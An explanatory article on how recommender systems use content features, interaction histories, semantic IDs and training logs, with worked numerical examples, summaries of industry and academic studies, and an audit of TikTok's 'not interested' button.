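# How input data and objective functions shape what recommender systems show

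## Inputs taken from the content itself

A recommender system, or recommender, chooses what to show each person from a catalogue of items, such as videos, posts, songs or products. Large recommenders usually cut the catalogue to a shortlist of candidates first. A ranking model, or ranker, then predicts how the person will react to each candidate, and the system uses the predictions to put the candidates in order. Designers decide what information the system reads before it makes a prediction (its inputs). They also decide what it should maximise (its objective), which is often engagement, meaning users' moment-to-moment actions such as clicks, likes and viewing.

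A content feature is an input that a recommender computes from an item itself. A video's content features include the words in its title, the speech on its soundtrack and the objects in its frames. The other big source of inputs is the interaction history, the record of what people clicked, watched, liked and skipped. Content-based filtering recommends items that resemble the ones a user has already liked, so it needs a little history from that user but none from anyone else.

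### How a video becomes numbers

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that "content" in recommender systems usually means metadata, such as the title and description, and less often the full file. Newer systems process the file itself. *FLUID* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that engineers at TikTok and its parent company ByteDance built for livestreams. It cuts a stream into two-minute slices. A vision model converts the frames of each slice into a series of lists of numbers, and a text module does the same for the title, the speech transcript, the on-screen writing, the streamer's biography and the viewers' comments. A language model processes both series together, and a final layer compresses the result into 128 numbers. These are the slice's embedding, its position in a space where nearby points count as similar.

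The meaning of "similar" depends on how engineers trained the encoder. FLUID trained its encoder on pairs of a search phrase and a clip that people had liked, shared or watched through, so that it would place each phrase close to its clip. User behaviour therefore shaped this content embedding before the system recommended anything.

A classifier uses the same material to estimate the probability that a video belongs to a category somebody has defined in words. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a deployed classifier with four categories: clickbait, sexually suggestive content, poor quality and misleading promotion. Clickbait, for instance, covers thumbnails, titles or captions that attract views by promising something the video doesn't deliver. The engineers fine-tuned their models on yes-or-no judgements by human labellers. They also split the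 written guideline into clauses and used the models to check the video against each one.

The recommender then has to match the embedding to a person. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for cooking and one for sport. (Real ones have hundreds or thousands of unnamed numbers.) A user has watched two videos to the end, at (1.0, 0.0) and (0.8, 0.4). Their average, (0.9, 0.2), can represent her. To score a candidate video, the system takes the dot product of this average and the video's embedding, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results.

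- A sourdough tutorial at (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.
- Football highlights at (0.1, 0.9) score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27.

The tutorial ranks first.

### New videos, named categories and a blind spot

That sum doesn't depend on how many people have seen the tutorial, so the system can compute it for one posted a minute ago. This is the main advantage of content features, because the usual alternative fails on new items. Most large recommenders give each item an arbitrary ID number and attach to it a list of numbers that training adjusts as people react. A new item has no reactions, so its list carries no information. This is called the cold-start problem, and it is most extreme for livestreams. Half of them end within about 40 minutes, and Yuan and colleagues at TikTok found that the ID's numbers had not settled by then. For ordinary posts, Narayanan explains that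 content matters most just after publication, and that behaviour comes to matter more than content as the record grows.

Classifying content also lets designers target a named category, such as clickbait. Suppose the classifier gives the sourdough tutorial a 0.9 probability of being clickbait, and the designers multiply every score by (1 − 0.5 × that probability). The tutorial falls from 0.74 to 0.41 and still ranks above the football. If they replace 0.5 with 1, the tutorial falls to 0.07 and ranks below the football. A platform can treat medical advice or spam the same way, before anyone has viewed the post. Narayanan observes that platforms increasingly use such scores in ranking and show high-scoring posts to fewer people, with hate-speech scores as the standard example.

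A second sourdough video could also sit at (0.8, 0.1). In the first, a retired chemist explains fermentation for forty minutes. In the second, two brothers shout and wreck a kitchen for ninety seconds. Both score 0.74 for this user, and they would tie for every other user too, though hardly anyone who enjoys one will sit through the other. Viewing records would soon distinguish them. A better encoder would catch some of the difference, since length and shouting are both in the file. But *Better Generalization with Semantic IDs* (Singh, Vu and colleagues, 2023) describes a YouTube video encoder that turns sound and picture into 2,048 numbers capturing what a video is about, and these two videos are about the same thing.

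Some of what people respond to isn't in an item's content. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Where to Go Next for Recommender Systems?* that a clothes shopper reacts to price and to how well a garment sells. A photograph shows neither, but the numbers a system learns for the garment's ID can reflect both, because it learns them from who buys the garment.

### Content against ID in direct comparisons

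That 2023 study, from Westlake University, is the usual starting point for asking which kind of input predicts better. Earlier comparisons had mostly changed several things at once, but the researchers changed only the part of the model that represents the item. One version learned a list of numbers for each ID, and the other used a pre-trained text or image model that they trained further for the recommendation task. The news data had article titles, the H&M clothing data had product photos, and the data from the Chinese video site Bilibili had cover images. The score is the percentage of test cases in which the item the user chose next appeared in the model's top ten.

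| Items tested | News: ID / content | Clothing: ID / content | Video: ID / content |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17.71 / 18.68 | 6.84 / 7.24 | 3.03 / 3.28 |
| At least 200 interactions | 22.00 / 21.73 | 11.15 / 11.10 | 10.04 / 9.98 |
| Fewer than 10 in training | 0.004 / 3.06 | 0.37 / 1.10 | 0.36 / 0.64 |
| Absent from training | 0.01 / 0.59 | 0.01 / 0.68 | 0.01 / 0.08 |

Content won slightly overall, lost by a hair on popular items and won enormously on rare and new ones. (The encoders vary a little between rows, and the two bottom rows come from separately collected test data, so only the comparisons within a cell are safe.)

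These results depended on using SASRec, a model that processes a user's history as a sequence, and on continuing to train the encoder. With an older design that scores one user-item pair at a time, IDs scored higher on all three datasets, with 4.93 against 1.87 on clothing. When the researchers computed the embeddings once and froze them, the news score fell to 13.93 and the best video score to 0.79. In the most demanding case, training the encoder along with the recommender took more than 100 times the compute and time of the ID model, so a result on 128,000 videos is weak evidence of what would work on a platform with billions.

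Singh and colleagues at YouTube had the same problem. When they replaced video IDs with frozen content embeddings in a production ranking model, its click predictions got worse. They attributed this to the loss of the ID table, which had let the model memorize individual videos in a way that fixed content descriptions can't. A model with up to twice as many layers did beat the ID version, on new videos and overall, but it would have needed considerably more computing power to run.

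In *Are Multimodal Embeddings Truly Beneficial for Recommendation?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) replaced the text and image embeddings in 14 models that use both with random noise or constants, during training as well as in use. On Amazon baby products, three of the models lost between 29.5% and 43.0% of their accuracy, mostly because of the missing text. Removing only the images barely changed accuracy, and in one case accuracy rose slightly. *Do Recommender Systems Really Leverage Multimodal Content?* (2025) reports a similar test with noise in place of image features and likewise concludes that the models use the content itself and don't just benefit from the extra capacity.

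Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Multimodality Improve Recommender Systems as Expected?*, found that good models using only interaction history often match or beat models that also use content inputs. This is consistent with the noise tests, because a model can rely heavily on its content inputs and still do no better than a well-tuned model without them. Content inputs showed the clearest benefit for users and items with few interactions, and at candidate generation, the early stage that cuts the catalogue down to a shortlist. Images were more useful than text for short videos, while text was more useful for shopping, so the Amazon finding about pictures should not be applied to TikTok.

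The live tests of 2026 are more informative because they measure what people did when the recommendations changed. *IDProxy* (2026) reports that on the Chinese social app Xiaohongshu, ordinary multimodal embeddings added little to a ranking model built around IDs, because they are distributed so differently from the ID embeddings. When the engineers trained the content model to imitate the ID embeddings, predictions improved, roughly twice as much for posts under 24 hours old as for all posts.

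FLUID went furthest. Its engineers removed the candidate's ID from a livestream ranker altogether and put codes computed from the content in its place. They compared three variants with the existing ID-based system in an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the changed version:

| Change against the existing system | ID plus content codes | No ID, no codes | Content codes, no ID |
|---|---|---|---|
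| Quality watch duration | +0.43% | −0.02% | +0.55% |
| Views of new rooms | +1.15% | +1.58% | +2.05% |
| Views of niche rooms | +0.69% | +2.23% | +2.87% |
| Time spent | not significant | −0.05% | +0.07% |

The surprising result is in the middle column, where deleting the ID alone moved views towards new and niche rooms and slightly reduced time spent. This suggests that the ID had been limiting those rooms' views. The order of training also mattered. When the engineers trained IDs and content codes together from scratch, the model relied on the ID and the codes added nothing. The gains came when they added the codes to an already trained model and then phased out the ID. This may partly explain why the Westlake researchers found no benefit from combining the two in one model. However, livestreams are about as favourable a case for content as exists, and the ranker kept using the user's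 own history throughout.

### Semantic IDs

FLUID's codes are an example of a semantic ID, a short sequence of code numbers that is computed from an item's content embedding and replaces its arbitrary ID. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial, lists deployments in ranking at Google, Kuaishou and Meta. Semantic IDs are a compromise between frozen embeddings and arbitrary IDs. Frozen embeddings generalise to new items but give the model nowhere to store what it has learned about particular ones, while arbitrary IDs let it store this but don't generalise. Arbitrary IDs also collide in practice. YouTube's baseline had on the order of ten million table rows for hundreds of millions of videos, so unrelated videos shared a row at random.

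The usual method is residual quantisation. It rounds an embedding off in several passes, each pass correcting what the one before left over. Take the sourdough tutorial at (0.8, 0.1), with two tiny codebooks (numbered lists of reference points):

1. The first codebook holds point 1 at (1.0, 0.0) and point 2 at (0.0, 1.0). Point 1 is nearer, so the first code is 1.
2. Subtract that point from the embedding. The remainder, or residual, is (−0.2, 0.1).
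3. The second codebook holds point 1 at (0.2, 0.0), point 2 at (−0.2, 0.0) and point 3 at (0.0, 0.2). Point 2 is nearest to the residual, so the second code is 2.
4. The semantic ID is (1, 2). Adding the two chosen points gives (0.8, 0.0), close to the original. A third codebook would reduce the error further.

The football highlights at (0.1, 0.9) get the code (2, 1). In a real system, training also sets the codebooks by penalising the difference between the original embedding and the one rebuilt from the codes. Singh and colleagues used eight passes with 2,048 points in each codebook.

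The early codes group videos coarsely, and later codes add finer distinctions. In a four-code version, YouTube videos that shared only the first code had an average cosine similarity of 0.41 (1 means their vectors point the same way), and these groups typically held 150,000 to 450,000 videos. Videos that shared two codes had an average similarity of 0.68, in groups that typically held 20 to 150. Videos that shared three codes had an average similarity of 0.91, in groups of at most a few videos.

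The ranking model then learns a list of numbers for each code or run of codes, rather than for each video. A new video starts with what the model has learned from older videos that share its codes. In the 2023 tests, pairs of codes and learned groupings of codes both predicted clicks better than random IDs when the model had the user's watch history, with clear gains on videos uploaded that same day. Without the watch history, the simpler versions did worse overall than random IDs.

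Three years later, *Tokens are All You Need* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reported that YouTube's homepage ranking model no longer had any embeddings for individual video IDs. Overall metrics did not change in the A/B test, but the click-through rates YouTube uses to track fresh videos rose by 1.11% over seven days, 0.85% over one day and 0.59% over three hours. The engineers also had the model rebuild an approximate content embedding from the codes while it runs. On the homepage, this raised a combined measure of long watching and positive reactions, such as likes and saves, by 0.22%. For new users the gain was 0.28%, with an uncertainty range of 0.01% to 0.56%.

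In *PLUM*, He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model generate the semantic ID of the video to recommend. They started with Google's Gemini 1.5 and trained it further on a half-and-half mixture of watch histories and video metadata, so that it would connect the codes in semantic IDs with ordinary words. Then they trained it to produce the codes of the video a user clicked next. YouTube uses the resulting model for candidate generation, both for long videos and for Shorts, its short-video feed.

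The PLUM paper compares its model with YouTube's best existing candidate generator, which holds most of its parameters in ID tables. PLUM spread 95% of its impressions (single showings of a video to a user) over 2.6 times as many different long videos and 13.2 times as many different Shorts as the existing system. On long videos, its click-through rate was 1.42 times as high. Watch time per view was only 0.72 times as high, but viewers watched a larger fraction of each video, which fits a shift towards shorter ones. In a live experiment, one group of users got extra candidates from PLUM and another got the same number from the existing system. The PLUM group watched 0.80% more long videos and 0.39% more Shorts, and YouTube's satisfaction measure was 0.06% higher for long videos and 0.39% higher for Shorts.

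PLUM changed the architecture and the inputs together, so these figures can't be credited to content codes alone. In a smaller test that isolated the codes, the clicked video was among the model's ten guesses 14.4% of the time with PLUM's new version of semantic IDs, against 12.3% with the earlier version. Removing a new training term that gives similar codes to videos people tend to watch together lowered the figure from 14.4% to 12.6%. Reverting from several content embeddings to one instead lowered it to 12.8%. A good part of the value of these content codes therefore came from viewing records.

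Academic claims for semantic IDs deserve more suspicion. In *Codebook-Based Semantic IDs in Generative Recommendation*, Gusak and Frolov (2026) reran six published semantic-ID systems on a standard set of Amazon beauty products. They changed only the loss function (the formula for prediction error that training minimises) of SASRec, the ID-based rival. Properly trained, SASRec beat all six, which found the right item 1% to 26% less often. They don't dismiss the industrial results, but note that live gains are clearest for new items and discovery, and usually smaller for items the system already has plenty of data on.

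### Do content inputs give designers more control?

Content labels let a designer adjust how often a recommender shows a named category. A designer who wants less clickbait, for example, can rank items with high clickbait scores lower. But the adjustment is only as good as the labels. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), a language model labelled the topics of YouTube videos with 72% precision and 73% recall against human judgement. If a platform used these labels to demote a topic, about 28 of every 100 demoted videos would be mistakes, and it would miss about 27 of every 100 videos on the topic. For another label, the two human annotators agreed only moderately before they settled their differences.

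Embeddings, which the systems described above rely on heavily, don't give designers this kind of control. A single coordinate of a 2,048-number video embedding has no name or obvious meaning, and neither does a coordinate learned from clicks. Choosing content inputs also does not keep behaviour out, because likes and viewing shaped the encoder in FLUID and the codes in PLUM.

Semantic IDs look more legible when their codes are read in order, since a code means little apart from the codes before it. In an example from FLUID, the pair of codes (39, 41) groups swimming clips, and (17, 26) groups dancing clips. *Not All Branches Are Equal* (2026) measured how much the order matters on four-code IDs. Items that shared only the first code had an average similarity of 0.740. Items that shared the last three codes but not the first averaged 0.582, close to the average of 0.570 over all pairs. A rule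 such as "demote everything whose third code is 63" would therefore demote an almost arbitrary set of items. A designer could instead act on a whole prefix like (39, 41), after someone had looked at what it contains.

Researchers can also label concepts in embeddings learned purely from behaviour, which further weakens the case for using content. They do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts each embedding into a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. In *From Knots to Knobs* (2026), researchers labelled the units by the items that activate them, then turned units up or down to steer the recommendations. Many units matched recognisable concepts even though training had used no metadata. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) reports the same kind of control for models that process histories as sequences.

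Describing items in words is a more direct way to give people something they can adjust. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) proposes turning each item into a written summary and merging the summaries into a profile that the user can edit. It also notes that Instagram already lets people adjust and reset the interests behind their Reels, its short videos. Users can change only what the summaries describe. If the summaries mention "sourdough" but not the manner of presentation, the profile still treats the chemist and the two brothers as a single interest.

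## Inputs taken from what users did

A recommender can distinguish the chemist's video from the two brothers' video once a few hundred people have watched them, because different people finish each one. Collaborative filtering uses such differences to predict a person's reaction to an item from the reactions of people with similar histories, without any information about the item's content.

Amazon ran the first widely known large system of this kind in the late 1990s, recommending items that other customers had bought along with a given item. Arvind Narayanan explains in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that such a system fills a homepage by merging the "also bought" lists of everything the customer has viewed or bought. In 2006 Netflix published 100 million film ratings by half a million users and offered a million dollars for the most accurate predictions. By the end of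 the contest all the top teams used matrix factorisation, which models the whole table of users and items with a limited number of hidden attributes.

### Factorising a small table

Suppose four people have watched these percentages of four videos:

| | Chemist on sourdough | Brothers wreck kitchen | Glacier lecture | Lawnmower race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 20 | 74 | 32 |
| Ben | 10 | 90 | 18 | 74 |
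| Chloe | 60 | 50 | 59 | 52 |
| Dev | 40 | 70 | 43 | ? |

Dev hasn't seen the lawnmower race. To predict what percentage of it he would watch, we can give every person two numbers and every video two numbers, and assume that the percentage watched is the dot product of the two pairs. We then look for numbers that reproduce the known percentages.

1. Many sets of numbers fit equally well, so fix two videos to keep the sums easy. The chemist gets (1, 0) and the brothers get (0, 1).
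2. Each person's numbers must then equal their percentages for those two videos. Ana is (80, 20), Ben is (10, 90), Chloe is (60, 50) and Dev is (40, 70).
3. Call the race's numbers x and y. Ana's row requires 80x + 20y = 32, and Ben's requires 10x + 90y = 74. The solution is x = 0.2 and y = 0.8.
4. Chloe's row provides a check: 60 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.8 = 52, which is what she watched.
5. For Dev, 40 × 0.2 + 70 × 0.8 = 64. The prediction is that he will watch 64% of the race.

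The same method puts the glacier lecture at (0.9, 0.1), beside the chemist, although their subjects are unrelated, and puts the race near the brothers. The two sourdough videos are further apart than any other pair in the table, though a content encoder might place them at the same point. A person might call the attributes "patient explanation" and "mayhem", but the calculation used neither idea. Narayanan notes that, with enough viewing records, matrix factorisation similarly identifies film genres without any genre labels.

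Real tables are mostly empty and have no exact solution, so training starts from random numbers and adjusts them to reduce the sum of (actual percentage − predicted percentage)² over all known cells. Nobody fixes two videos as reference points, so an attribute can be an awkward blend, such as explanation minus half of mayhem, without making the predictions any worse.

Netflix had about 18,000 titles at the time. Narayanan considers factorising the full table unworkable for social media, where there are billions of posts and new ones arrive constantly. Platforms still place users and items in a shared space, but usually compute the positions with a neural network.

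### From a table to a sequence

A table of this kind has one cell for each person and video, and it doesn't record when or in what order people watched the videos. Dev's 40% for the chemist video counts the same whether he watched it two years ago or a minute ago, right after three other baking videos.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes HSTU, a model built by Meta's engineers that reads a user's history as a timeline of alternating items and actions. For example, the timeline might show a glacier lecture, which the user watched to the end, and then a lawnmower race, which the user skipped. To rank a candidate, the engineers add it to the end of the timeline, and the model predicts what the user will do next. To generate candidates, the model predicts the next item that the user will respond to positively.

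The engineers' previous models relied on thousands of input features, many of them handmade summaries such as a user's past click rate on a topic. HSTU dropped the numerical summaries because a long enough timeline of a user's actions contains the events they summarise. The old model's predictions got worse when the engineers restricted it to the features HSTU used, so HSTU was extracting information from the raw record that people had previously had to code by hand.

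The amount of a user's past activity on a topic is a sign of how strong their interest is, but a standard transformer obscures it. It converts the relevance of past events into shares that add up to 1, so someone who watched 40 baking videos out of 100 looks much like someone who watched 4 out of 10. HSTU, a modified transformer, leaves out this step and so preserves information about the amount. On synthetic data with a changing catalogue, this change put the right item in the top ten 44.7% more often.

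In live tests, HSTU raised Meta's main engagement measure by 12.4% and its main consumption measure by 4.4% over the previous ranking model. These are very large gains for a mature platform, but the new model was also 285 times as computationally complex, so the tests don't isolate what sequences add.

Meta has since extended the sequence to include the videos it is about to show. *LIGE-GR* (Srinivas, He and colleagues, 2026) added a small transformer that revises the predicted likes, follows, shares and watch time for each video based on the videos above it in the same list. A third prank video in a row can then score lower than the first. Together with a new method of searching for the best list, this raised time spent by 1.14% on Instagram Reels and 0.72% on Facebook Video.

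Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, merged candidate generation and ranking into one model, OneRec, which generates the semantic ID of the video to show. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the model's input includes the user's last 20 interactions, 256 earlier ones with a strong positive response, and a lifetime record of up to 100,000 videos. The lifetime record is too long to process directly, so the system groups similar videos and uses one representative for each group. The entries include the creator, the time of the interaction, the seconds played, the video's length, and actions such as likes and follows.

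The engineers compared this full set of inputs with a version that had only the IDs of the 256 well-received videos. With the full set, the predicted rate of long views rose from 49.4% to 55.0%, and the predicted rate of likes from 3.9% to 4.4%. Kuaishou's existing ranking model estimated these rates, so they don't measure what people did.

In a one-week live test on 5% of traffic, OneRec raised time in the app by 0.54% on Kuaishou and 1.24% on its Lite version, compared with a complicated older system. These gains depended on a separate reward model, which scored the generated videos and chose among them. Without it, the long histories and the generator roughly matched the older system on time in the app, but likes fell by 2.0% and 2.6%.

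Recommender systems have kept using longer user histories. *Beyond Item IDs* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google short-video system's predictions improved with each increase in watch history from 400 videos to 2,000. The upgrade from 800 to 2,000 videos raised satisfied watch time by 1.42%, but it also replaced video IDs with semantic IDs and enlarged the model. *SepLRM* (2026) reports gains in live use from ByteDance models using sequences of 5,000 events for shopping on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and 10,000 for advertising.

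### Actions as evidence

Heavy users generate these records quickly. Narayanan imagines someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos, which last 20 seconds on average. That is about 5.3 million seconds, enough to watch some 263,000 videos in full. With an equal number of skips, TikTok would have more than half a million records of her behavior. If she liked one video in 25, only about 21,000 of those records would include a like.

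This volume is one reason platforms moved from ratings to behaviour, a step that YouTube's engineers had documented by 2016. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, add that behaviour avoids the ambiguity of rating scales, on which one person's four stars may be another's three. It has ambiguities of its own, however, and they differ by action:

| Action | How common | How deliberate | How a system can misread it |
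|---|---|---|---|
| Watching to the end | Very common | Hardly at all | Short clips end before anyone decides; the phone may be playing to an empty room |
| Skipping | Very common | Slightly | The viewer may dislike it, have seen it before or be in a hurry |
| Liking | A few per hundred views | Fairly | Some likes are favours to friends |
| Commenting | Usually uncommon | Very | An angry argument can resemble enthusiasm |
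| Sharing | Uncommon | Very | People also share things to mock them or warn others |
| Tapping "not interested" | Rare | Very | The objection may be to the video, the creator or the whole topic |

How often users engage with recommended posts varies a lot between platforms. Narayanan puts the chance below 1% on most of them and a little over 5% on TikTok. In the OneRec test, Kuaishou's predicted probabilities were 89% for a view, 4.4% for a like, 2.2% for a follow and 10.1% for a comment. The comment figure looks too high to be the rate at which people write comments.

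Users' common actions are mostly ambiguous, and clear ones are rare. More data reduces some of this ambiguity. One unfinished prank video means very little, but fifty are decent evidence that a person doesn't like pranks. More data can't correct a consistent bias, though. If viewers finish a ten-second clip simply because it is short, a million completions will be as biased as a hundred. Narayanan suspects that this is why videos under 15 seconds continued to dominate TikTok after it allowed longer ones. OneRec's inputs include both the seconds played and the video's length, which at least lets the model distinguish ten seconds of a ten-second clip from ten seconds of a lecture. People also disagree about whether an action, even when interpreted correctly, shows what somebody wants.

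"Not interested" should be the easiest of these actions to interpret, yet many TikTok users complain that it doesn't work.

### An audit of TikTok's negative signals

In May 2026, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues at Northeastern University published a controlled test of that complaint, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They ran automated accounts in TikTok's mobile app on simulated Android phones, with five runs each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. A language model classified each video as on or off topic using its description, hashtags and creator profile. Its labels agreed well with those of human labellers, but it missed about a fifth of cooking videos, so the cooking counts are probably too low.

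To compare two responses to the same feed, the researchers needed accounts with identical histories. They recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok as it watched and skipped videos, changed the data to identify a new account, and sent it again. In a check with cooking videos, four accounts cloned this way received feeds statistically indistinguishable from the original's, while accounts with no history saw far fewer cooking videos.

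Each run had three phases of 200 videos.

1. **Building an interest.** An account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through its main feed, watching videos on the topic in full and skipping everything else within two seconds. A comparison account skipped everything.
2. **Signalling disinterest.** Two clones of the interested account skipped every video. Two others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "not interested".
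3. **Changing course.** One account from each pair went back to watching the topic, and its twin carried on as before.

The researchers counted a "relapse" when the account that changed course received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin did.

| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic's share of the feed, interested account | 44.5% | 38% | 44.5% |
| Topic's share of the feed, comparison account | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
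| Runs in which "not interested" reduced the topic more than skipping | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Relapses after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Relapses after "not interested" | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A smaller preliminary test gives a better sense of the size of the effect. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16% for clones that skipped them, and 4.75% for clones that tapped "not interested". The last figure was not significantly different from that of accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. The clones that tapped had watched each cooking video first, so the tap outweighed the positive signal from watching. Each tap therefore seems to carry a lot of weight, but many people may never find the button because TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press.

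In the experiment, the accounts that relapsed had gone back to watching the topic, rather than merely ceasing to object to it. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) goes further than this when it describes the algorithm as relapsing unless a user keeps giving the same feedback. A recommender that responded to 200 videos of disinterest would be expected to respond to renewed interest too. Still, the finding is uncomfortable for somebody who is trying to give up betting videos and has one bad evening. In one betting run out of five, a whole phase of "not interested" taps failed to prevent the return.

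Kaplan and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to real users. Their accounts never liked, shared, commented or followed anyone, and each had only one interest. Real people object less persistently, and may find a new interest that displaces the old one. Location and browsing history may also affect what they see, and TikTok can change the system at any time. The researchers add that a drop can be statistically significant and still be much smaller than the user expected. Somebody who taps "not interested" probably expects to see no more of that content, so I think this point resolves much of the disagreement between the audit and the complaints.

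### Why an audience changes the balance

Content matters less as a video gains viewers because their behaviour becomes a much more precise guide. Suppose a content model can predict the share of viewers who will finish a video, with a typical error of 15 percentage points. If the true share is about half, the finishing rate among the first ten viewers has a typical error of about 16 points, so the two estimates deserve roughly equal weight. After 1,000 viewers, the error in the observed rate falls to 1.6 points while the content model's error stays at 15, so the best weighted average puts about 99% of the weight on behaviour.

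At candidate generation, Zhai and colleagues found that their model's top 100 candidates included the right item 11.6% of the time with content features only and 35.6% of the time with interactions only, compared with 29.0% for Meta's older system. This doesn't contradict the result from the TikTok livestream ranker, which did better without item IDs. Behaviour enters a recommender through both the numbers that represent the item and the history that represents the user, and the livestream engineers had changed only the first.

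Relying on behaviour creates problems for designers, which are easiest to measure for new uploads. When Sun and colleagues replaced the video IDs in watch histories with content-based codes, satisfied views rose by 0.86% overall and by 6.81% for recently uploaded videos. The old IDs had been holding new videos back, much as IDs had with TikTok's livestreams.

Designers also lose some control over what the system can infer about people. A few years ago, Netflix users complained that the company seemed to choose thumbnails by race, such as by showing Black viewers an image of two minor characters who were Black. Netflix replied that it doesn't ask for anyone's race. Narayanan points out that the complaint and the reply can both be true, because viewing histories differ between groups and a model can infer something close to race from them, even if the database has no field for it.

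Another limitation is that records of what users did don't include their reasons. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), from the Kuaishou team behind OneRec, explains that models trained only on sequences of items had learned which videos tend to follow which, without any reasoning about why. Having earlier models write out their reasoning before recommending brought no significant advantage, largely because they lacked information about what the items contained. It began to help after the team trained a model to connect item codes with descriptions in words and gave it a structured way to reason about a user's interests.

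Viewing records also don't distinguish a good video from a copied one that holds attention equally well. Kuaishou has many content farms, accounts that mostly repost and clip other material. According to the *OneRec Technical Report*, their share of impressions rose significantly under the new system when engineers left out the usual filters. The engineers then set a limit on that share and reduced the reward for content-farm videos whenever the share exceeded it. Exposure to these videos fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable. The engineers first had to identify which videos came from content farms, because viewing records don't include that information.

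## Which records the model learns from

Engineers choose which records to train a model on separately from which information it uses about a person. A platform can keep the same input features and still change its recommendations by training on records from different people or a different month. For example, in the prediction that Dev would watch 64% of the lawnmower race, Dev's own history supplied only his two numbers, 40 and 70. The race's numbers, 0.2 and 0.8, came from Ana and Ben.

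Suppose Ana and Ben are British, and the platform retrains the model on two Americans instead, who watched as much of the two sourdough videos as Ana and Ben did but only half as much of the race (16% and 37%). The same equations now give the race the values (0.1, 0.4), and the prediction for Dev falls to 40 × 0.1 + 70 × 0.4 = 32%, even though neither Dev nor the model's input about him has changed.

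Engineers also choose how far back the records go. A year of records contains more examples of rare interests, but last week's records are a better guide to what users want when an election or the Oscars dominates the week.

### Why logs are a biased sample

The log contains reactions only to items the platform showed, whichever people and dates the engineers pick. This limitation is called exposure bias. The old system showed people items it predicted they would like, so the log contains many reactions to a topic from its fans and few from anyone else.

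Click logs also reflect position bias, because people pay more attention to items near the top of a list. Suppose 80% of people notice the first post on a page and 20% notice the fifth, and 10% of those who notice each post click on it. The log will show click rates of 8% and 2%, even though the posts are equally appealing. A model trained on those rates will rank the first post above the fifth again.

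### Inverse propensity weighting

One remedy is inverse propensity weighting, which divides each logged reaction by its propensity, the probability that the system would show that item to that person. Reactions from people who were unlikely to see the item therefore count for more.

Suppose a platform has 2,000 users, of whom 1,000 are railway fans. It shows a video about model trains to 900 of the fans, and 270 like it. It also shows the video to 100 of the other users, and 5 like it.

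1. The logged like rate is 275 ÷ 1,000 = 27.5%.
2. A fan had a 0.9 chance of seeing the video, so each fan's like counts as 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. The 270 likes become 300.
3. Anyone else had a 0.1 chance, so each of their likes counts as 10. The 5 likes become 50.
4. The corrected rate is 350 ÷ 2,000 = 17.5%.

The estimate is (1/N) × Σ(y/p), where N is the number of users, y is 1 for a like and 0 otherwise, p is the propensity, and the sum runs over everyone who saw the video. The estimate works because each person enters the log with probability p and is then counted 1/p times, so each person counts once on average. The same division corrects for position, since 8% ÷ 0.8 and 2% ÷ 0.2 both equal 10%.

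The 27.5% figure accurately describes the audience the system already picks. The 17.5% figure is the one to use when deciding whether to show the video to everyone. If the model's input includes whether someone is a railway fan, it can learn the separate rates, 30% for fans and 5% for everyone else, without any weights. Weighting helps when the model lacks the information that decided who saw the video, or when engineers want to estimate from old logs how a new ranking rule would have performed.

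The method fails when some people had no chance of seeing the item. If the platform had shown the train video only to fans, no weighting of their records could show what other people think of it.

Very small propensities also make the estimates unreliable. If the platform had shown the video to 10 of the others instead of 100, each of their likes would count as 100. With a true like rate of 5%, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten likes it, which makes the estimate for the whole group zero. A single like makes the estimate 100, twice the true figure of 50. Engineers often cap the weights to reduce these swings, but this brings back some of the original bias.

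The propensities also have to be right. Suppose the 100 non-fans who saw the video had all recently searched for trains, and only 1% of the other 900 would like it. The true number of likes among non-fans is then 5 + 9 = 14, but the weighted estimate is still 50, and no one could detect the error from the log of likes.

### Exploration

A ranker that always shows the highest-scoring item gives every item a probability of being shown of either one or zero, which is the worst case for propensity weighting. Exploration avoids this by showing some items whose appeal is uncertain.

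Suppose 20% of people would like video A and 25% would like video B. The platform shows each to ten people, and by luck three like A and one likes B. After ten showings each, A, the worse video, leads about 29% of the time. If the platform then shows only the leader, A's measured rate settles near 20%, while B's stays at 10% because nobody sees B again.

Now suppose the platform gives B 5% of 1,000 daily impressions. After one day, B would have an expected 12.5 more likes from 50 more viewers, which would bring its rate to 13.5 ÷ 60 = 22.5%. A's rate would be 193 ÷ 960 = 20.1%, so B would overtake A.

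If only 10% of people would like B, using those 50 impressions for exploration would reduce daily likes from 200 to about 195. More refined methods reduce this loss by exploring an item less as they collect more data on it. Engineers also know the propensities of the random showings, so they can use them for weighting.

### How recommendations become training data

A recommender trained on yesterday's log determines what people can react to today, and today's log trains the next version. Because of this loop, biased logs can do more than the limited harm they would do if engineers used them only once.

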